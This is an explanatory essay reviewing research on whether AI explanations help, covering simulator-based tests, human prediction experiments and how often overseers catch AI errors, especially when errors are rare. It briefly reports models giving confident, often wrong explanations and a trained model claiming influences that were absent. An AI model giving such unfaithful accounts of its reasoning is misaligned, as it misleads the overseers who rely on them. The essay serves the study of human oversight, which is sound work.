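The two strongest simulators still gained less after this adjustment, so limited room for improvement explains only part of the difference. They may have already worked out the easier parts of the explanations on their own, which would leave mostly hard questions. Normalised gains are also unreliable near the maximum score. From a baseline of 92 out of 100, two lucky answers would make up a quarter of the possible gain.

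The highest achievable score is usually below 100%, because a model may give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a simulator that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have had a normalised gain of 78%.

A strong simulator can also lose accuracy by following explanations that would help a weak one. Suppose explanations point to the right answer 75% of the time and simulators always follow them. A simulator that was 60% accurate without them gains 15 percentage points, while one that was 92% accurate loses 17. A similar effect could explain why the trained explanations helped weak simulators and hurt strong ones. Karvonen and colleagues blame explanations that were confident, specific and often wrong. In a separate test, users gave their own opinion before asking for a moral judgement. When that opinion had influenced its answer, the trained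 Qwen3-8B reported the influence 84% of the time, but it also reported an influence 82% of the time when there was none.

The ceiling doesn't explain why the ordinary explanations failed. They didn't help even the weak simulators, and Opus 4.8 got only about 74% of similar questions about Gemma 3 right without any explanation. That left plenty of room for improvement, although nobody knows how many of the remaining answers a simulator could have predicted without running the experiment.

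### Lucky guesses and refusals to guess

Lucky guesses on two-option questions lower a simulator's measured uplift, as they do for people. The gains of 18–24 points for step-by-step reasoning came from written answers, so they are hard to compare with Mayne and colleagues' gains of 4–11 points.

In Hong and Roth's yes-or-no study, the scoring probably exaggerated how much the explanations helped. Simulators could reply that they couldn't guess, and the researchers counted this as wrong. In one condition, GPT-3.5 answered 57% of the questions without the explanation and 91% with it. Its score rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had guessed at random whenever it declined, its scores would have been 69% and 85%, a gain of 16 points instead of 33. The averages should also be treated with some caution, because a few rows of the published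 results list more correct answers than questions answered.

An explanation can also make a simulator more likely to give one particular answer. When the model's answer stayed the same, Mayne and colleagues' simulators wrongly predicted a change in 17–39% of cases without explanations and 12–20% with them. The researchers interpret this drop as explanations correcting a bias. That may be right, but a confident text that conveyed nothing about the model might also make a simulator less likely to predict a change. The researchers report that their conclusions hold with other baselines.

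Karvonen and colleagues found a shift of this kind. They gave Opus 4.8 another AI system's descriptions of Gemma 3's internal activity. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. These changes cancelled out, so the descriptions didn't improve accuracy overall.

### Does the altered question need the explanation?

Dana's explanation named missed payments and existing debt. If the altered question removes her missed payments, a simulator can guess from common sense that her chances improve. If the altered question is about whether the bank would lend to a company, the explanation doesn't help. A better alteration might reduce the loan from £10,000 to £8,000. A simulator using common sense could guess that this would get her approved, but the explanation suggests that loan size mattered less than her payment record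 and debt.

The four studies differ in how often they ask the useful kind of question. Mayne and colleagues changed one or two features of a short description, and a model that explains its decision will often mention those features. Karvonen and colleagues edited long, messy prompts and note that explanations often don't address the particular edit. They suggest this difference in tasks may explain why their results are less positive than Mayne and colleagues'.

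Two questions about the same passage can be so similar that the reasoning for one nearly answers the other. In an example from Hong and Roth's passage study, the reasoning included the observation that the passage didn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine. The altered question was when that office was founded. The simulator predicted "1890" without the reasoning, but correctly predicted that the model would give no answer when it had the reasoning.

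Simulators, like people, can also score well by solving the task themselves. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave simulators only a description of a classification task and the class names. On several datasets, the simulators still predicted more than 70% of the model's outputs. The model was right on half of the test items and wrong on the other half, so these simulators must have shared at least 40% of its errors.

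Language models acting as test-takers, or simulators, may barely use the explanation. One of the models being explained sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. One explanation linked dentists to words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another offered only academic words such as "Professor" as evidence against the label. Simulators averaged 71.2% with either explanation. When the researchers hid the class names, the best explanation was one that revealed them, which is a form of leakage. The simulators were fairly small models that did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might use explanations better.

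Telling the simulator not to solve the task may not be enough. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns the simulator that the model makes mistakes and that predicting the correct answer will not work. But when Poché and colleagues explicitly told simulators to imitate the model, the simulators' scores generally fell. Poché's team recommends including more of the model's errors in the test and choosing tasks that the simulator can't easily solve.

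Much of the uplift from an explanation may not depend on which model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain fell only from 36% to 32%. In the passage study, Llama 3's reasoning added 24 points to predictions of its own answers and an average of 18 to predictions of other models' answers. Most of the benefit seems to come from information about the task, which would help a simulator predict any competent model. It is therefore useful to compare each explanation with one from another model, as well as with no explanation.

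### What simulator scores say about people

Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with people's. On factual questions, Cohen's kappa was 0.49 between GPT-4 and a person and 0.50 between two people. On a second task, predicting which of two replies a model would prefer, it was 0.30 between GPT-4 and a person and 0.27 between two people. An older model agreed with people much less, with a kappa of 0.34 on the factual questions and 0.06 on the second task.

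GPT-4 was about as good a stand-in as another person by this measure. But GPT-4 and the people all saw the explanation and followed the same rule for deciding what it implied, so their agreement on how to read it doesn't show that explanations help people and simulators equally.

Hong and Roth's yes-or-no study suggests that people gain less from explanations than language models do. In the study, 28 student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be due to chance or practice. On the full set of questions about GPT-4, the weaker language model acting as test-taker gained about 30 points and the stronger one about 17. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, because people had to choose yes or no, but the 16 points left in the coin-toss example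 are still far more than the 2 points people gained.

On four of the seven kinds of altered question, people started with scores between 36% and 58% and gained less than one point on average, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain the small human gain. Some explanations seem to have misled people. After reading one that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, a participant inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's answer.

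People and simulators also made different predictions. On the questions that both answered, the weaker simulator agreed with people 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. The stronger one averaged 57% with or without them. If people are right 63% of the time, a simulator is right 75% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on about 57% of yes-or-no questions. The simulators are therefore little help in predicting which questions people will get wrong. Using several simulators may not help much, because their predictions can be similar. Three of those tested by Poché and colleagues gave the same prediction about 85% of the time.

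People's average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. An explanation that makes people much more confident but hardly more accurate could do harm at a bank, and a simulator's accuracy score can't show whether an explanation has this effect.

If an explanation improves a simulator's predictions of the model's answers, that is evidence that the explanation contains useful information, but weak evidence that people will find and use it. A lack of improvement is also hard to interpret, because a strong simulator may already know what a loan officer would need to be told. A weak simulator isn't a good substitute for the loan officer either, because it may struggle to understand the text, while she lacks knowledge of the model.

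The bank could sensibly use simulators to compare twenty drafts of an explanation and find altered questions that can't be answered by common sense. It should then test the most promising drafts on its own staff, using the same questions and answer options, and ask the staff how confident they are. If the drafts that help simulators most also help staff most, the bank has some reason to rely on simulators for the next round of drafts.

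## What a test score says about catching AI errors

Suppose the bank tests its staff on the best draft of its explanation and they do well. Their job is to oversee the model, so they need to notice when it wrongly rejects someone like Dana and do something about it. A good test score is some evidence that they can do this, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

### How the job differs from the test

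A loan officer usually sees one decision at a time. She has no list of possible errors, doesn't know whether the decision contains one, and may go days without seeing any. The table shows which test format comes closest to each part of her work.

| Part of the job | Closest format | What the format leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a single output | A right-or-wrong judgement on one case | In most tests about half the cases are wrong |
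| Saying what is wrong without a list of faults | An open question | The question implies that there is something to find |
| Recognising that nothing is wrong | A forced choice that includes "no error" | The other options show where to look |
| Knowing where the model tends to go wrong | Behaviour prediction | People don't have to say what the right output would be |
| Staying alert through long runs of sound outputs | A long session with a few planted errors | Few researchers run one |

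Judging two cases side by side is easier than judging one at a time, as the work at the bank requires. Someone with a d′ of 1 scores 76% when shown two cases together but 69% when shown one.

Someone can predict a model's behaviour and still be unable to catch its errors. The loan officer can already see the model's output, so she needs to know whether it is right. She could predict every decision, including the wrongful rejections, and still catch no errors if she assumed that the model had good reasons for all of them. Prediction helps her mainly when it reveals a pattern that she can recognise as a fault, such as the model rejecting people who have just changed jobs. But some people predict well without being able to name the pattern, as 11 participants did in the experiment by Baer and colleagues.

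### Predicting the AI and deciding with its help

The best-known evidence that prediction tests can mislead comes from *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which reports two online experiments with the same 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four photographs of meals the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

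In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw each meal, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw the recommendation alone, and 18 had no help.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the AI correctly, all questions | 64% | 64% |
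| Predicted the AI correctly when its explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction test showed no difference between the explanations. But when people made their own decisions and the AI was wrong, those shown photographs of similar meals were right more often, by 15 percentage points. In one example, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and people could see the mistake by comparing the photographs.

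People's opinions changed between the experiments too. After the prediction task, 58% said they trusted the AI with similar meals more, and 62% said they would prefer to use it. After the decision task, 65% trusted the AI with ingredient lists more and 63% preferred it, although they had accepted its errors more often than the other AI's.

Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from attention. People can't do the prediction task without studying the explanation, but they can decide about a meal without reading it. A third study fits this account. Its 11 participants thought aloud while making decisions, which probably made them think harder about the explanations, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task.

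The difference in performance is less dramatic than the paper's title suggests. Averaged over all questions, the two explanations did about equally well in both experiments, and the difference appeared only when the researchers looked separately at the AI's errors. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time, so each person saw only about three errors with each explanation. But the researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

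The prediction test was also poor. Participants knew the true fat content, so they could have matched the AI about 75% of the time by always giving the true answer, but they scored 64%. Results from a better prediction test might have been closer to those from the decision task.

In the decision experiment, people were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendation, and 74% when they also saw an explanation. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored about 75%. So a bank that saw only the rise from 68% to 74% couldn't tell whether its staff had become better at catching errors or just more likely to agree with the AI.

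### Judging one prediction or choosing among four

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of testing whether visual explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. It first appeared in 2021 and was published at a conference in 2022, so it also predates today's language models. Most of its 19 studies, each with 50 people, used a model that identifies bird species.

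In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the one they thought was correct, so guessing would give 25%. The researchers hid the species names to stop people from using what they knew about birds.

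They tested four methods. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps. ProtoPNet matches parts of the photograph to patches from training images, and ProtoTree arranges such patches in a decision tree. The last column below covers only photographs that the model classified correctly.

| Method | Believed right predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Picked the correct species from four |
|---|---|---|---|
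| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, meaning that an explanation inclines people to think the prediction is right.

The two tasks give opposite impressions of Grad-CAM. It did best by far in the distinction task, at nearly three times the chance level. In the agreement task, people shown Grad-CAM explanations believed 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the incorrect ones. If half the predictions were correct, people would judge only about 53% of them accurately.

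Results for photographs the model got wrong help explain this. People shown four Grad-CAM heatmaps for one of these photographs identified the correct species only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. But when asked which species the model had predicted, they were right 53.6% of the time. The heatmaps seem to have shown people the model's prediction. When the model is right, its prediction is also the correct answer, so people get credit on the distinction task for identifying it. An overseer already knows the model's prediction, so she gains little from a heatmap that shows it.

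The study tested ordinary online participants on unfamiliar birds, and Kim and colleagues say an ideal study would use bird experts. An expert who sees a heatmap highlighting the wing might know that the two species can't be told apart by their wings. The results therefore show that the heatmaps didn't make up for missing expertise, but not that they are useless.

### Catching errors and raising suspicion

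A person can catch many errors by distrusting every output. Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024), in *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, asked 139 people to judge whether an image classifier was right, using six kinds of explanation. The classifier was right in half of the cases. Five of the explanation methods produce heatmaps, and the sixth, confidence scores, shows how much higher the model scored its first choice than the next two.

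| Explanation | Questioned wrong outputs | Questioned right outputs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 64.4% | 24.8% | 69.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 42.1% | 21.6% | 60.3% |
| LRP | 41.7% | 25.2% | 58.3% |
| SHAP | 78.1% | 66.5% | 55.8% |
| LIME | 50.0% | 41.0% | 54.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 50.4% | 43.9% | 53.2% |

Labarta and colleagues conclude that SHAP did most to help people question the AI. People using SHAP questioned 78% of the wrong outputs, but they also questioned two-thirds of the right ones. If the score counts only the share of wrong outputs questioned, a person who called every output wrong would get a perfect score. Based on the study's averages, d′, which measures how well people tell right outputs from wrong ones, is about 0.35 for SHAP, 0.59 for Grad-CAM and 1.05 for confidence scores. People using Grad-CAM missed more errors than people using SHAP,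 but they were somewhat better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

Participants knew the true label of each image but not the model's output, which is the reverse of an overseer's position. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that this setup was somewhat artificial. The study also had no group without explanations, so the scores can't show how much any explanation method helped.

#### Faults nobody has mentioned

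Sometimes the fault lies in the model as a whole. A model that reads X-rays may have learned to recognise the tag a hospital puts on its images, and it will seem accurate until another hospital uses it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately built such faults into models. They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only one of the two groups that the model might rely on an irrelevant cue.

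Without an explanation, the median rating for the faulty model was 4, whether or not people had been warned. Among people who hadn't been warned, it fell to 3 with each of the three explanation methods. Among those who had, it fell to 2 with concept activation and to 3 with the other two methods. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as "striped pattern", so the user has to know which concept to name.

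With two of the methods, people who had not been warned rated the faulty model a point lower than a sound one, so they had apparently noticed something. Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that none of the methods worked for these people is therefore slightly too harsh. But a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from using the model. In separate tests without people, heatmaps also highlighted the irrelevant cue for models that ignored it, so someone who spotted a highlighted tag could be raising a false alarm.

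*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown cues after all, and proposes a score for comparing explanation methods on this task. The score can show that an explanation contains a trace of the fault, but a person still has to notice that trace without knowing what to look for.

People can also misread an explanation even when they know exactly which fault to look for. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) describes an experiment about the health of imaginary aliens in which participants had to say whether a model used a forbidden feature called "glow". Four of them checked whether glow had the smallest weight, but any nonzero weight meant the model was using it. A loan officer could make the same mistake with a feature the law forbids the bank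 to use.

### Checking the work of language models

A language model usually explains its answers in fluent prose, which could make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave five groups of 25 high-school graduates entrance-exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry that most of them couldn't solve. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong.

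| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| The model's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted right answers 21 points more often than wrong ones, whether they saw reasoning text or arguments for and against the answer. This doesn't support their claim that only the arguments made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that reasoning text was persuasive without being informative. Reasoning text made people accept more right answers and didn't change how often they accepted wrong ones. Arguments for and against had a smaller effect on right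 answers but also made people reject more wrong ones, which is better if accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake. Each percentage is based on about 100 answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

Explanations worked better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its prediction found the right answer 27.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for people who also saw an explanation from a language model. Agreement with right predictions also rose, from 62.5% to 89.2%. The kind of question may explain part of the difference between the two studies. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check each step of an argument, whereas Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that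 their participants couldn't check.

The format of the reasoning may matter too. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning from GPT-5 in six formats and planted errors in some of it. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people located 95.5% of the planted errors and saw an error in 7.7% of the sound texts. With a format that states a plan before carrying it out, those figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. Yet more people preferred the format with the plan (26%) than the plain step-by-step one (22%).

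These scores probably overstate how well people would do at work. Each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, so they could find a wrong number by comparing versions. The differences in false alarms are based on very few answers. Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, and the lowest and highest rates, 7.7% and 20.8%, match 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24.

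Catch rates are lower in experiments closer to real work. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), doctors reviewing messages that an AI had drafted for patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's assessments of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the sound assessments.

The experts in that study also gave their own ratings, and could revise them after seeing the AI's. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI had a planted error and 17% where it was sound. Noticing an error therefore made little difference to whether they revised their rating. Most tests of explanations end when the participant answers, so these experts would pass as successful overseers whenever they spotted an error.

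Checking an AI agent is harder still, because the agent may take dozens of steps before anyone looks at its work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people reading a log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. A new display designed for the study, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar result from 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no error message, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

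People may also stop checking once they like the conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment in which readers often overlooked flaws planted in a model's reasoning about moral questions when they agreed with its verdict. A loan officer who already thinks Dana is a bad risk may likewise overlook flaws in the explanation for her case.

### When errors are rare

Nearly all of these experiments included far more AI errors than an overseer would see in practice. Suppose a reviewer at the bank catches 70% of the model's errors and wrongly flags 30% of its sound decisions. The reviewer would score 70% on a test where half the decisions are wrong, but at the bank the model might make only 20 errors in 1,000 decisions.

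| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Sound decisions | 294 | 686 | 980 |
| Total | 308 | 692 | 1,000 |

Only 14 of the 308 flags are right, or 4.5%. In general, if *r* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of errors caught and *f* the share of sound outputs wrongly flagged, then:

share of flags that are right = *rh* / (*rh* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

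The reviewer is as accurate as before and judges 700 of the 1,000 decisions correctly. But overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because someone who approved everything without reading it would get 980 right.

If a second person needs five minutes to check each flag, it takes the bank about 26 hours to find 14 errors. That may be worthwhile for wrongful mortgage rejections but not for typing errors in a newsletter. For at least half of the flags to be right, the reviewer could wrongly flag no more than 14 of the 980 sound decisions, or 1.4%.

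The reviewer could flag fewer decisions, but would then catch fewer errors. A catch rate of 70% with 30% false alarms corresponds to a d′ of about 1.05. If the assumptions behind d′ hold, a reviewer with the same ability who wrongly flagged only 5% of sound decisions would catch about 28% of the errors, which is five or six of the 20, and raise 49 false alarms. The experts who checked the teaching videos had a similar d′. With their catch rate of 44% and false alarm rate of 10%, they would catch about nine of the 20 errors and raise 98 false alarms.

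#### Rarity changes how people judge

The calculation assumes that the reviewer still catches 70% of errors when errors are rare, but people tend to catch a smaller share. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students sorted pictures of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. As cancerous cells became rarer, students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. When one cell in ten was cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, even though they knew the proportion.

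Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. If each person misses more than half of the errors, a majority vote will usually miss them too. Seven students voting together did worse on these cells than a single student.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 290 users of an app for labelling medical images. One image in five was cancerous, but the researchers mixed in other images on which users got feedback. When half of the feedback images were cancerous, users missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms. The bank could similarly slip known errors into its staff's work and tell them afterwards what they had missed. But with only 20 real errors in 1,000 decisions, even a small rise in the false alarm rate would add a lot of checking.

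People can also learn to rely on an AI after a long run of correct outputs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Even in this experiment, the 30% error rate in the later suggestions was many times the error rate at the bank.

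### What failing an easy test shows

Researchers can reasonably defend simplified tests as a way to screen out unhelpful explanations. The tests are easier than real work because participants know that there is something to find, pay attention for 20 minutes and meet plenty of errors. If an explanation doesn't help them even then, it is unlikely to help a tired loan officer. A failed test can therefore save the cost of a study with real staff, although a pass proves little. Doshi-Velez and Kim likewise recommend simplified tasks for general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they are very short of time.

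*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) applies this idea before any people take part. It trains a program to do the user's task from the same information the user would see. If the program can't do the task, the explanation may not contain what the user needs. In the experiments, people did significantly better with the explanations the program had identified as promising.

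The defence holds only if the test is easier than the job and requires the same knowledge. At the bank, a fair version would give staff ten complete applications with the model's decisions and explanations, tell them that five of the decisions are wrong, and let them take as long as they like. If they do no better than people without the explanations, and enough people took the test to rule out chance, the bank has good reason to drop that explanation. The same staff would be unlikely to find 20 errors in 1,000 decisions with less time and no warning.

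Many current tests are harder than the job in some way. In a recall test, the loan officer can't look at the explanation, and in a test with hidden labels or invented aliens, she can't use her knowledge of lending. A reader could fail the test by Levy and colleagues but still notice a mistake in the model's arithmetic. A test can also be so hard that everyone scores close to chance, and then a good explanation looks no better than a bad one.

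Buçinca and colleagues found that photographs of similar meals had an advantage over a list of ingredients in the cases where the AI was wrong. A researcher who ran only the prediction experiment would have concluded that the photographs had no advantage.

An explanation can help with oversight without teaching anyone how the model works. Suppose the loan officer reads that missed payments counted most against Dana, looks at the file, and sees that the three missed payments belong to another customer with the same name. She has caught a serious error, but she may have no idea how the model weighs missed payments against income. If the bank asked her to predict the model's decision on Sam, she might do no better than a colleague who had never seen an explanation.
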